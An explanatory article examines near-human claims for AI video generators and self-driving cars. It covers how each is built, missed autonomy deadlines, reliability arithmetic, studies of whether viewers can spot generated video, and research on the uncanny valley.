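# Near-human claims for AI video and self-driving cars, and the rare failures that remain

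## What is claimed of video generators and self-driving cars

A video generator is a program that turns a written description or a still picture into a video clip. A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a trip. Engineers develop the software for both by training large neural networks on recordings, using captioned video for the generators and road traffic for the cars.

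People tend to describe AI video generators and self-driving cars as almost finished. They say that generated video is nearly real but still looks wrong, and that cars are nearly autonomous but still kill people. Both descriptions are now dated. Viewers often mistake short generated clips for real footage, and Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes injury rates well below those of human drivers. The remaining problems are rare failures, meaning errors that happen too seldom to show up in a demonstration or an average score but often enough to matter in wide use.

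### From noise to frames

Most leading video generators are diffusion models, which produce a clip by removing noise from random static. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes the method behind Sora, the company's first video generator.

Training starts with compression. A video holds too many pixels for a network to process cheaply, so OpenAI trained one network to squeeze each video, in both space and time, into a much smaller set of numbers. Software then cuts this compressed video into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture for a short stretch of time. Patches play the part that tokens, the fragments of text inside a chatbot, play in language. The engineers add random noise to the patches and train a second network, a transformer, to predict the clean patches from the noisy ones and the video's caption. In the textbook form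 of the method a noisy patch is a weighted sum:

noisy patch = *a* × clean patch + *b* × random noise

The weights vary during training so that the network learns to handle every level of noise, from almost none to almost pure noise. OpenAI also trained a separate model to write very detailed captions for the whole training set, and found that this made the generated clips follow their prompts more closely.

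When a user requests a new clip, a language model first expands the short prompt into a longer description. The program then fills a grid with patches of pure noise, and the size of the grid sets the length and shape of the video. The transformer predicts a clean version that fits the description, the program removes a little of the noise, and the two steps repeat many times. Finally, a decoder converts the cleaned patches into pixels. According to OpenAI's launch page, *Sora*, the model handles many frames at a time, which helps keep a person's appearance the same when they go out of view and come back.

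This procedure includes no explicit list of objects or law of motion. OpenAI reported that steady three-dimensional scenes and objects that persist while hidden had emerged from scale alone. Regularities that arise this way can also fail, and the company listed cases where they did: glass shattered wrongly, objects appeared from nowhere, long clips lost coherence, and a person bit a cookie without leaving a mark.

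### From sensors to a planned path

A driving system turns sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*, an October 2024 essay from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, describes most of the steps in Waymo's system at that time.

Cameras, radar and lidar record the car's surroundings. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses; cameras measure depth poorly and radar only roughly. Perception software divides the scene into objects and computes a box around each. A prediction module then estimates where every other road user is likely to be one, two and three seconds later. A planning module selects a path that avoids those positions and follows the traffic rules and the route, and control software converts the path into steering and braking.

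Prediction is hard because road users react to one another. If a car wants to turn left across the paths of two others, the nearer one may slow to let it through, the nearer one may keep going while the farther one slows so that the car can turn between them, or the turning car may wait for both. Each added vehicle multiplies the number of possible sequences. Waymo's researchers found that a transformer could handle this if they treated driving somewhat like a conversation, with the network outputting short tokens of movement, such as "turn 5 degrees left", much as a language model outputs words. It learned traffic habits, including subtleties that no driver's manual mentions, from the recorded paths of human drivers.

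Unlike Waymo, Tesla relies on cameras without lidar. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that millions of inexpensive cars with cameras will record more unusual situations than any person could meet in a lifetime. Stratechery saw some merit in this argument. Hand-designed parts, such as Waymo's boxes, make mistakes easier to trace and gave better results in 2024, but in chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods with more data and computing power eventually outperformed hand-designed ones. Both approaches have since put cars on public roads without drivers, so the debate is now about how far each can expand and at what cost.

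### Levels, domains and nines

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and handles the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches constantly and remains responsible |
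| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over at once on request |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing |

Driver assistance means Level 2, and driverless operation means Level 4, in which, within set limits, nobody in the car is responsible for the driving. A Level 2 car may go for hours without a correction, but the person behind the wheel is still responsible. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes people still arguing in June 2026 over whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the system it sells to car owners, was "effectively" Level 4. One reader proposed "Level 2++", which the scale does not include.

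A self-driving system's operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company intends it. Rain and flooding still cause trouble, and Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) notes that both firms have concentrated on the warm southern states, and that Waymo's northernmost service area is Denver. A domain can shrink abruptly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway rides in all its American markets, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

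Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, even though the step from two nines to three raises the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

The long tail is largely what prevents more nines of reliability. It consists of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of all cases. A large fleet will meet situations that a single driver may never see, such as a mattress on a motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light in fog, and many others that nobody thought to write down. In a December 2015 interview, Musk referred figuratively to the "8 billion corner cases of earth" (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*).

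### Promises and dates

In that same interview, Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, on any road and in any condition, with perhaps another year before regulators agreed. Fifteen months earlier, he had said five or six years. He spoke of "level 4" on an older American government scale, where 4 was the top level and meant the car could handle an entire trip. On today's scale, a car that could drive on any road in any condition would be Level 5.

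In April 2017, Elon Musk told a TED audience that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of that year without anyone touching the controls. He also said people would be able to sleep safely at the wheel in about two years, according to the transcript in Bronner (2017), *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk’s ‘Boring’ TED Talk*. At an investor event in April 2019, he moved the date to 2020. Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla’s Autonomy Day Event*, reported a plan for owners to lend their cars to a driverless taxi service. Musk expected more than a million of these taxis on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*. Stratechery pointed out that Tesla had not deployed one by October 2024.

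Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a company monitor in the passenger seat. A handful of fully driverless cars followed there in January 2026, according to Understanding Robots, a publication on autonomous machines. That was eight years after the deadline Musk had set in 2015 for cars that could drive themselves on any road, and the driverless cars operated only in Austin.

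He knew about the long tail of rare failures. He told Korosec that "demoware is easy; production software is hard," and he said on the TED stage that nobody could sleep if a car crashed one time in a thousand. Even so, he misjudged by most of a decade how long it would take to deal with those failures.

Promises about video are more recent. On 15 February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora clips of up to a minute, called the results realistic, and wrote that the model understood how things exist in the physical world. On the same page, it admitted that a cookie might show no bite mark after someone bites it. In December 2025 the video company Runway (2025) advertised "cinematic, photorealistic outputs" from its Gen-4.5 model. Google made its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generally available on 5 November 2026, with faces, clothing and packaging text that hold steady as the camera moves. According to Mediasat's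 *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), Google conceded that the model still struggles with fast sports action and complex physics. The weaknesses that makers admit to have become narrower but have not disappeared, since OpenAI had already listed physics among Sora's in 2024.

According to 天极网's Chinese news roundup *AI模型与应用密集上新*, that Google model led the text-to-video and image-to-video boards in November 2026 on Arena, where people vote between the outputs of rival models. The model's clips run from 3 to 15 seconds. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a ranking from the same month that treats built-in sound as standard and 15 to 30 seconds as the usual length. At least one of the ranking's top three models has open weights, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Waymo has the longest driverless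 record on American roads. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, counted 13 metropolitan areas where it had commercial service on 1 September. Understanding Robots reports that Waymo has about 4,000 vehicles and, by the company's own count, had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July. Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas and Florida, and in November it began public rides in Dallas with the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles nationwide in the autumn.

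### Four questions for a near-human claim

Near-human performance means a result close to that of people on a stated measure, under stated conditions. Advertisements usually leave out the measure and the conditions. To test such a claim, one has to know the task, which humans were used for comparison, whether the result describes the average or the worst case, and the conditions under which it holds.

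The task being tested can be narrower than it appears. In San Francisco, Zoox riders outside its invitation-only programme must start at one storefront and end at one of about a dozen destinations the company has chosen. A perfect record on those trips would be little evidence that the cars could take a stranger from any address to any other. Video rankings are limited in a similar way. Raters in the Artificial Analysis arena compare the outputs of competing models without knowing which model made which, and a formula borrowed from chess converts their choices into an Elo score. Runway's Gen-4.5 scored 1,247, higher than every rival at the time. But the arena compares generators only with each other, so a model could win by a wide margin and still fool nobody who saw its videos beside real footage.

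"Human" covers a wide range as well. Musk's standard in 2015 was an accident probability lower than a person's, but he did not specify what kind of driver. The average over all drivers includes those who are drunk, exhausted or newly licensed, so a sober, experienced driver on the same streets is a higher standard. Understanding Robots gives a first-hand account of a ride in a Zoox that came up to a portable road sign in its lane, reversed for about 100 feet and then went round it. An experienced driver would presumably have changed lanes much sooner. For video, the range of viewers runs from someone scrolling on a phone to a film editor or someone who knows the person in the clip.

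That Zoox manoeuvre was the only apparent slip in five rides, three of them with Waymo and one with Tesla, but the writer concluded almost nothing from the good result. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even a mediocre system would be expected to complete ten or a hundred faultless rides, as an excellent one would. Only large driverless fleets produce enough data to tell the two apart, but regulators would like that evidence before they allow such fleets. A showcase of video clips has the same weakness. OpenAI stated that every video on the Sora page came directly from the model without modification, which rules out retouching but doesn't show how many clips the company made and threw away.

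What an accurate number means depends on the conditions behind it. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area covers a huge territory and isn't limited to favourable routes, but every car has a safety driver behind the wheel who can prevent a mistake before it is recorded. On 11 November 2026 the Texas registry listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 from Waymo. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), which made the count, warned that the registry shows neither how many trips the cars make nor whether a safety person rides along. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused zero injuries, but this can't be compared with a human rate without the mileage.

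A percentage also needs a unit. Take a car that completes 99.9% of its *trips* without a failure, and another that completes 99.9% of its *miles* without one. Over a ten-mile trip the second car has to succeed ten times in a row:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

A car that is 99.9% reliable per mile fails on about one ten-mile trip in a hundred. A car that is 99.9% reliable per trip fails on one in a thousand, so two cars with the same advertised figure can differ tenfold in how often they fail. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York, roughly 2,800 miles, 99.9% reliability per mile gives about a 6% chance of arriving without a failure. This calculation assumes that failures occur independently in each mile. Real failures cluster around places like construction zones, so some routes would do much better than the formula predicts and others much worse.

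A self-driving car with 99.9% reliability, whether per trip or per mile, is not reliable enough for a passenger to sleep in. At 99.9% per trip, a car that makes two trips a day fails about once every 500 days. At 99.9% per mile, it fails about once every thousand miles, while a human driver who has one serious crash in 50,000 miles is at 99.998% per mile. How bad these failure rates are depends on whether "failure" means a crash or a wrong turn, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

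## Testing whether viewers can tell generated video from real footage

Researchers test the realism of generated video by mixing it with real footage and asking people which clips are which. They usually report detection accuracy, the share of clips that viewers label correctly. If half the clips are real, guessing yields about 50%, so an average near 50% means that viewers could hardly tell the two apart. Averages in the main tests of 2025 and 2026 range from 57% to almost 88%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in test design.

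### Building the test

Viewers could guess from the subject alone whether a clip is generated, so researchers pair generated clips with real footage of similar scenes. For *The Turing Reel* (2026), Runway tested its own Gen-4.5 model by having it continue from the first frame of real stock clips of faces, moving people, animals, nature and cities. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with filmed physics demonstrations and Google's Veo 3.1, and cropped out the visible watermarks. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) paired clips more loosely, by topic, and never showed one person both clips in a pair.

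When a generator starts from a real first frame, it gets lighting, texture and faces from an actual recording and has to generate mainly the movement. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects detection software, using one open video model, Wan2.2, and language models that other researchers had trained to spot generated video. On average, the language models caught 70.5% of clips made from text alone, 42.7% of clips that also had a real first frame, and 28.3% of clips that had both a real first and last frame. Older types of detector showed no such steady decline, and nobody ran this comparison on people.

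Viewing time also matters. Runway trimmed its clips to five seconds and gave people at most ten seconds with each. Shi and colleagues also used five-second clips but played each one twice while tracking viewers' eyes. In one generated clip, a dispenser pours juice into a glass, but the level never rises. People mostly watched the stream on the first showing and looked at the level on the second.

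Many of these tests used silent clips. Xue and colleagues muted every clip because only some of their generators produced sound. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), first called Video Reality Test, kept the sound wherever there was any. It used close-up recordings of tapping, brushing and cutting, which people watch for the sensation the sounds give them. In such a video, a sound that doesn't fit the movement is a strong clue that the video is generated.

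Social platforms compress videos to save space, which discards fine detail and can remove clues that a video was generated. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), ten rounds of this compression removed most of the fine-grained signal in a generated frame that some detection software uses. The effect on human viewers is less clear, since they also rely on coarser clues such as movement.

### Hits and false alarms

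Accuracy combines two abilities, catching generated clips and accepting real ones. Researchers speak of a hit when a viewer rightly flags a generated clip, and of a false alarm when a viewer wrongly flags a real one. Here are five imaginary viewers who each judge 50 generated and 50 real clips:

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything generated | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
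| Calls everything real | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| Suspicious | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 60% |
| Trusting | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 60% |
| Even-handed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60% |

A viewer who calls every clip generated will catch every fake without showing any ability to tell fakes from real footage. The suspicious viewer and the trusting viewer both score 60%, although the first would reject most genuine news footage and the second would believe most fakes. Their scores also depend on the mix of clips. If only 10 clips in 100 were generated, the same habits would give the suspicious viewer 36% and the trusting viewer 84%.

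Liang and colleagues used the opposite mix, with about nine generated clips for every real one. Their reviewers were right a little over 61% of the time. A reviewer who called every clip generated would have been right about 90% of the time.

To separate ability from habit, psychologists use two numbers from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

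Here z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for a viewer who flags real and generated clips equally often. The response criterion, c, is positive for a viewer who tends to answer "real" and negative for one who tends to answer "generated". Xue and colleagues' viewers correctly flagged 61.5% of generated clips and wrongly flagged 36.6% of real ones. Their average d′ was 0.66 and their average c was 0.02, so they had a modest ability to tell the clips apart and almost no bias towards either answer. Runway didn't publish a d′, but its percentages give a d′ of about 0.36.

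The same arithmetic can also check claims of bias. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) wrongly flagged 36% of real clips as generated and missed 43% of generated ones, so overall they answered "real" slightly more often than "generated". The paper nevertheless concluded that they tended to assume clips were synthetic. They did show this tendency with nature scenes, where they flagged about half of the real footage.

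### Results from 2025 and 2026

Older research dealt largely with deepfakes, media generated to look real, often to deceive. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, whose preprint was titled *As good as chance*. For deepfake faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's detection. Scores near chance are therefore not new, and accuracy hasn't fallen steadily since. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people scored 75.3% on a mixture of real clips and clips wholly or partly generated by software.

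| Test | Viewers | Generators | How viewers saw the clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1,043 | Gen-4.5 | 5 seconds, up to 10 seconds' viewing | 57.1% accuracy |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 8–12 seconds, silent, replay allowed | 60% accuracy |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | Silent, on a loop | 62.5% accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | Veo 3.1 | 5 seconds, played twice | 78.4% accuracy |
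| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Veo 3.1-Fast and three open models | From a few seconds to over 20, with any sound | 87.5% accuracy |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | Nine, including Kling and Seedance 2.0 | Crisis scenes, random order | 60.3% hits, 22.8% false alarms |

Versions of Veo appear in four of the first five rows. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers flagged only 43% of Veo 3 clips as generated, not much more than the 36% of real clips they flagged. People were right 78.4% of the time in a test of the later Veo 3.1, and 81.3% of the time in a separate test of its Fast version. Google probably did not make its model less realistic between versions. The later viewers either watched clips of pouring liquids and falling objects, seeing each clip twice, or watched close-ups of cutting and tapping with the sound on. Such scenes expose errors that a quiet landscape would not. The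 43% figure is also based on only six clips.

Accuracy also varied with scene content within single tests. Runway's viewers were right 58% to 65% of the time on clips with faces, hands or human action, but only 45% to 47% of the time on animals and architecture. In *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, 40 viewers averaged 70.8% on physics scenes and 62.0% on professional footage.

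Liang and colleagues offer the best comparison between generators, because all nine worked from the same real first frames and prompts. The clips showed wars, disasters and other emergencies, and reviewers could answer "real", "generated" or "uncertain". They judged 75.8% of clips from OmniWeaving, an open-source model, to be generated, compared with 59.7% from Runway, 45.1% from Kling and 40.7% from Seedance 2.0. Kling and Seedance largely succeeded, since reviewers failed to identify more than half of their clips as generated. But reviewers gave that answer almost twice as often for Seedance clips as for real ones, so they could still detect some difference.

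The highest score in the table, 87.5% accuracy from Wang and colleagues, needs more caution than the others. They had only 10 annotators, some of whom were researchers who work on video generation. They also reported that people had an average F1 score of 70, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of clips labeled fake that really were fake. If the clips had been evenly split between real and generated, 87.5% accuracy would mean an F1 of at least about 85. One kind of clip was therefore probably more common, in which case a viewer who always gave that answer would have scored above 50%.

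Wang and colleagues also gave the clips to vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text together. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 70.6%, and the other nine scored between 49% and 61%. The comparison somewhat favors people, since the models received only eight still frames from each video. Several models also relied on Sora 2's watermark, and when the researchers removed it, average scores fell by about 30 points.

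Short tests exaggerate the differences between individual viewers. In Xue and colleagues' study, the top quarter of viewers averaged 82% and the bottom quarter 45%, but each person judged only 18 clips. If everyone had the same ability, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the observed figure was 14. AI specialists don't necessarily do better than other viewers. In *Reality Perception Gap*, 212 undergraduates scored 55.0% on 22 difficult clips and 13 AI specialists scored 52.1%. The specialists identified only a third of the manipulated clips.

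### Who picked the clips

Runway generated each clip once, with default settings, and replaced none of them. Its 57.1% result therefore applies to ordinary output, although the company chose the scenes from a professional stock library. By contrast, Sarfraz and colleagues had five designers produce several candidates for each kind of clip and keep the best one. Xue and colleagues screened their clips for visual realism, tested 58 candidates on 100 people, and used the measured difficulty of each to help choose the final 42. Their 62.5% result is for selected clips, and viewers would presumably have done better on a random sample.

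Liang and colleagues' data illustrate how strong this effect can be. Three reviewers judged each of 16,038 generated clips, and all three answered "real" for 1,080 of them (6.7%). A company that built its showcase from those clips could truthfully report that its test viewers had detected none of them. When two more reviewers looked at the 1,080 clips, both answered "real" for only 633. At least one of the new reviewers did not answer "real" for the other 41%, so part of those clips' earlier success was luck.

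Ten takes of the same scene would give roughly even odds of at least one that fooled all three reviewers, if the takes varied as much as the clips in this collection did.

Tests can reasonably use either ordinary or hand-picked clips, depending on what the results are for. Someone choosing a video generator for everyday use needs to know how good its ordinary output is. A newsroom will mostly see clips that a forger has already selected, and film-makers discard failed takes before an audience sees anything. Results from hand-picked clips suit those two cases, as long as nobody quotes them as the model's typical performance.

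### Looking for fakes and scrolling past them

Most of these tests use a forced choice, in which viewers must label every clip "real" or "generated", and this alerts them that some clips may be generated. Shi and colleagues told people that some of the videos were AI-generated and asked them to explain what looked wrong whenever they flagged one. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared two clips presented one after the other and reliably identified the synthetic content. They did best when they could see the picture.

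People scrolling on a phone aren't asked whether a video is real. They watch it once, on a small screen, and may never wonder where it came from, so laboratory accuracy probably overstates how often they notice a fake. But social feeds include clues that laboratory tests remove, such as the account name, the caption and other people's comments. None of the six tests in the table measured how often viewers spot generated video without prompting, so the size of either effect is unknown.

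Making viewers more suspicious wouldn't necessarily help them tell generated video from real footage. In the two-phase study *seeing is not believing*, MIT Media Lab researchers showed 100 people either clearly labelled AI-generated videos or human-made ones, then showed everyone human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos doubted the real ones more and were less confident in their own judgement. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers of an unaltered video also said it had been digitally altered. If suspicion spreads this way, people could catch more fakes but also mistake more real videos for fakes, with no gain in accuracy.

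Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the test, Xue and colleagues' participants overestimated their rank relative to other people by an average of 12.8 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their answers were also more willing to share clips they thought were human-made. This is a correlation, and the researchers measured what people said they would share rather than what they shared.

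### How far "indistinguishable" goes

Runway announced that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell its output from real video. It counted a person as able to tell only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, which 99 of the 1,043 did. Someone who guesses will pass about once in fifty attempts, so passing is reasonable evidence that a person can tell the difference, but failing is much weaker evidence that they can't. A viewer with a true accuracy of 65% would still fail about three times in four. If every viewer had a true accuracy of 57.1%, about 8% would pass by luck, close to the 9.5% that Runway observed.

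The average is more reliable because it comes from more than 20,000 judgements. It is clearly above 50%, so viewers as a group could tell real clips from generated ones, but only slightly better than chance. The similar scores on real and generated clips show only that viewers didn't lean towards one answer, though Runway took them as a sign that people had no systematic strategy.

The company concluded from these results that the average person can no longer tell whether a video is AI-generated. Drew, in *AI Videos Nearly Indistinguishable From Real Videos, Runway Finds*, reported that Runway devised the test after its own employees began to have trouble telling the difference. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality*, the company's co-founder has the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues concluded instead that people can still identify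 generated videos "relatively easily". The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Runway tested stock scenes that people saw for a few seconds, while Wang and colleagues used close-ups in which sound, material and movement all have to match.

Runway also argued that viewers can't rely on their eyes to decide which videos to trust, and that files should carry metadata about their origin, as its own videos do. That argument holds up even on results much less favourable to the generators. People in Shi and colleagues' test had a warning and a second look, and still got more than one clip in five wrong.

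Average scores can also hide large differences between clips. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues showed 50 people 300 clips from five generators, including Sora 2, Kling 3.0 and Runway Gen-4.5. Viewers who thought a clip was generated rated its realism from one to five, and the researchers recorded a five for anyone who thought it was real. Of the 300 clips, 165 averaged above the midpoint. One Sora 2 clip averaged 4.5, while a clip of a row of dominoes from Adobe's Firefly averaged 1.0, the lowest possible score.

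The evidence for near-human realism covers single shots of about five to twelve seconds, often silent and often starting from a real photograph or video frame. It is strongest for animals, buildings and landscapes, and for hand-picked clips. None of the six tests set out to measure whether viewers would accept as real a conversation across several shots, a scene lasting minutes, or a generated video of someone they know well. The tests also did not include Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, the Google model that led Arena's video leaderboards in November 2026.

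## Testing whether almost-real video makes viewers uneasy

The uncanny valley is the proposed drop in liking for a figure that looks almost, but not quite, human. The common remark that AI video "remains in the uncanny valley" needs its own test, because viewers' accuracy at detecting AI video doesn't measure their unease. Viewers can enjoy a clip they know software made, as they enjoy cartoons, or mistake a clip for real footage and still find the person in it faintly repellent.

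### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor in Tokyo, proposed the idea in a short 1970 essay. *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), the first English translation he authorised, describes a graph of affinity, roughly liking or fellow feeling, against human likeness. An industrial robot sits near the start because it hardly looks human and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up the first hill. Affinity then drops below zero for nearly human figures and peaks for a healthy person.

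His main example was a prosthetic hand with wrinkles, veins and fingerprints. It passes for real at a glance, but someone who shakes it feels a cold, limp grip, realises it is artificial and finds it eerie. The eeriness could come from the clash between how the hand looks and how it feels, or from the discovery of having been fooled, and the example does not separate the two.

Mori also thought that movement raises the hills and deepens the valley. He described a robot, designed for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile looked fine at normal speed but creepy at half speed. He guessed that this reaction comes from an instinct for self-preservation, since a corpse is also an almost-human figure, but admitted that he hadn't considered the question deeply. He advised designers to aim for the first hill rather than full realism.

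The essay gives examples but no measurements. According to *No Place for Robots*, a critique of the original Japanese text, people have since come to treat the hypothesis almost as a natural law.

### What might cause the unease

One explanation is that some features look real, so the brain expects the rest to look real too, and the artificial ones clash with that expectation. An older explanation, which the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch published in 1906, is that viewers are unsure what they are looking at, for instance whether it is alive. A third, closest to Mori's own guess, is that a waxy or stiff face sets off an instinct to avoid corpses and disease.

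MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested the first two against each other. They took photographs of people, animals and objects, built a computer model of each, and made series of pictures that changed in steps from model to photograph. In one series, all the features became more realistic together. In the others, one group of features became more realistic while the rest became less so, so a human face might have lifelike eyes and mouth but computer-made skin and nose.

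Across three rounds, 548 people sorted and rated the pictures. Mixed features made people and animals look eerier and colder, but not objects. The pictures that viewers found hardest to classify were neither the eeriest nor the coldest, which counts against doubt about classification as the main cause. MacDorman helped develop the mismatch theory, so support from other researchers matters.

In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (2015), Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues report that all four of the studies they accepted on mixed levels of realism found the expected unease, as did three of four on realistic faces with odd features, such as enlarged eyes. Neither of the two studies on figures that were hard to classify found it. Only one study in eight supported the plain version of Mori's curve, in which any route towards human likeness passes through a dip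 in liking, and most found that people liked figures more as they became more human.

The case for mismatch looks weaker in Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*. Experiments that swapped features between faces, or paired a human voice with a synthetic face or the reverse, had no statistically significant effect on average. The two reviews drew on partly different studies. Of the four that Kätsyri and colleagues counted for mixed realism, the meta-analysis left out at least two, one because its images were faulty (a face had two sets of hair) and one because it was not designed to trace a curve. Mismatch is still the best supported of the three explanations, but fewer sound experiments support it than the 2015 score suggests.

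Evidence for the corpse-and-disease explanation is harder to interpret. People who find a figure eerie also tend to report fear and disgust, as the explanation predicts. But experiments with zombies and corpses prove little, since people dislike those for reasons other than their looking almost human. This explanation and the mismatch explanation could also both be true, because mixed features might trigger the instinct to avoid corpses and disease.

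Mori's claim about movement has the least evidence, which is a problem for anyone applying his curve to video. Kätsyri and colleagues found no sound study showing that movement deepens the valley. They set aside two conflicting results from unusual characters, an ill-looking face that put viewers off more when it moved and a zombie that put them off less. In the two studies that varied how human the movement was, viewers liked more human movement better, with no dip. The meta-analysis did find an effect in experiments that distorted movement, such as a person's gait. So distorted movement can be eerie, but the evidence that a flawed face becomes eerier when it moves is limited and mixed.

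### How large the effect is

Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman pooled 247 measured effects from 72 studies. They expressed each as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings:

*g* ≈ (average for one group of figures − average for the other) ÷ standard deviation

The pooled *g* was 1.01. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 1 means that the average almost-human figure is rated worse than about 84% of the figures it is compared with. The effect is large but probably overestimated. Effects were much bigger in small studies than in large ones, and *g* fell to 0.68 after the researchers removed the least precise quarter or so of the results. They also had to drop 26 otherwise eligible studies because of missing information, mostly about results that weren't significant.

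Almost-human figures were rated much lower than real people (*g* = 1.34), but this could partly reflect an ordinary preference for real people, which would produce a slope without an uncanny valley. Almost-human figures were also rated lower than clearly artificial ones (*g* = 0.64). This is stronger evidence for a valley, because a simple preference for realism would push the ratings the other way.

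Control over the pictures also matters. Many studies compared existing robots, animated characters and people who differed in pose, lighting and expression. Only three such studies used standardised pictures, and their average effect of 0.82 could have been due to chance. The meta-analysis covers papers from 2008 to 2021, so any conclusion drawn from it about today's video generators is an extrapolation.

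### From still faces to speaking ones

Still portraits were the first generated faces to avoid this unease. *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) found that people told real portraits from generated ones with 48% accuracy, about chance. Another group rated the generated faces as more trustworthy, giving them an average of 4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.48 for the real ones. The generated faces looked fairly average, and average-looking faces tend to seem trustworthy.

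A speaking face is harder to animate convincingly because the lips, eyes, cheeks and voice must match from moment to moment. *VTutor* (2025) compared an anime-style teaching character with SadTalker, a program that animates a realistic portrait to match speech. Several participants called the SadTalker face "unsettling", "creepy" or "weird". One said the anime character's cartoon mouth made it feel less creepy, much as Mori would have predicted, though some found its expressions unnatural too. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because another participant thought the anime character's lips also matched the sound better.

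Other results point the opposite way. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag had 491 people judge AI avatars presenting science, and the more realistic avatars seemed more trustworthy. The researchers took this as evidence against an uncanny valley, but it is evidence against a loss of trust rather than against unease. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Dai and MacDorman in which viewers rated 3D-animated doctors as eerier than either filmed or cartoon ones. The doctor's appearance had no significant effect on whether people intended to follow the advice, so a figure can evidently be both eerie and persuasive, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

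### Complaints about generated actors

In July 2026, discomfort with "AI faces" repeatedly became a trending topic in China, where tens of millions of people a day watch short dramas on their phones. In *AI脸让人生理性厌恶？*, a commentary for the news site Guancha, Xia Manbo (2026) reported that some viewers described a "physiological" disgust. The typical face had a high crown, large eyes, a narrow nose and cool white skin. Each feature was fashionable, but the combination made people uncomfortable.

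The Digital Beijing Science Center attributed the unease to movement. It argued that software could produce attractive features but struggled with small changes in the pupils, facial muscles that contract together, and light that shifts as a head turns. Real smiles are also slightly lopsided, and the generated ones were too even. This explanation is plausible, but neither the centre nor Xia reported an experiment. People who complain online are also a self-selected group, and some may have been tired of seeing the same face in every drama. Xia noted that real people's faces had provoked a similar reaction before AI, in heavily smoothed selfies and among influencers with overfilled faces.

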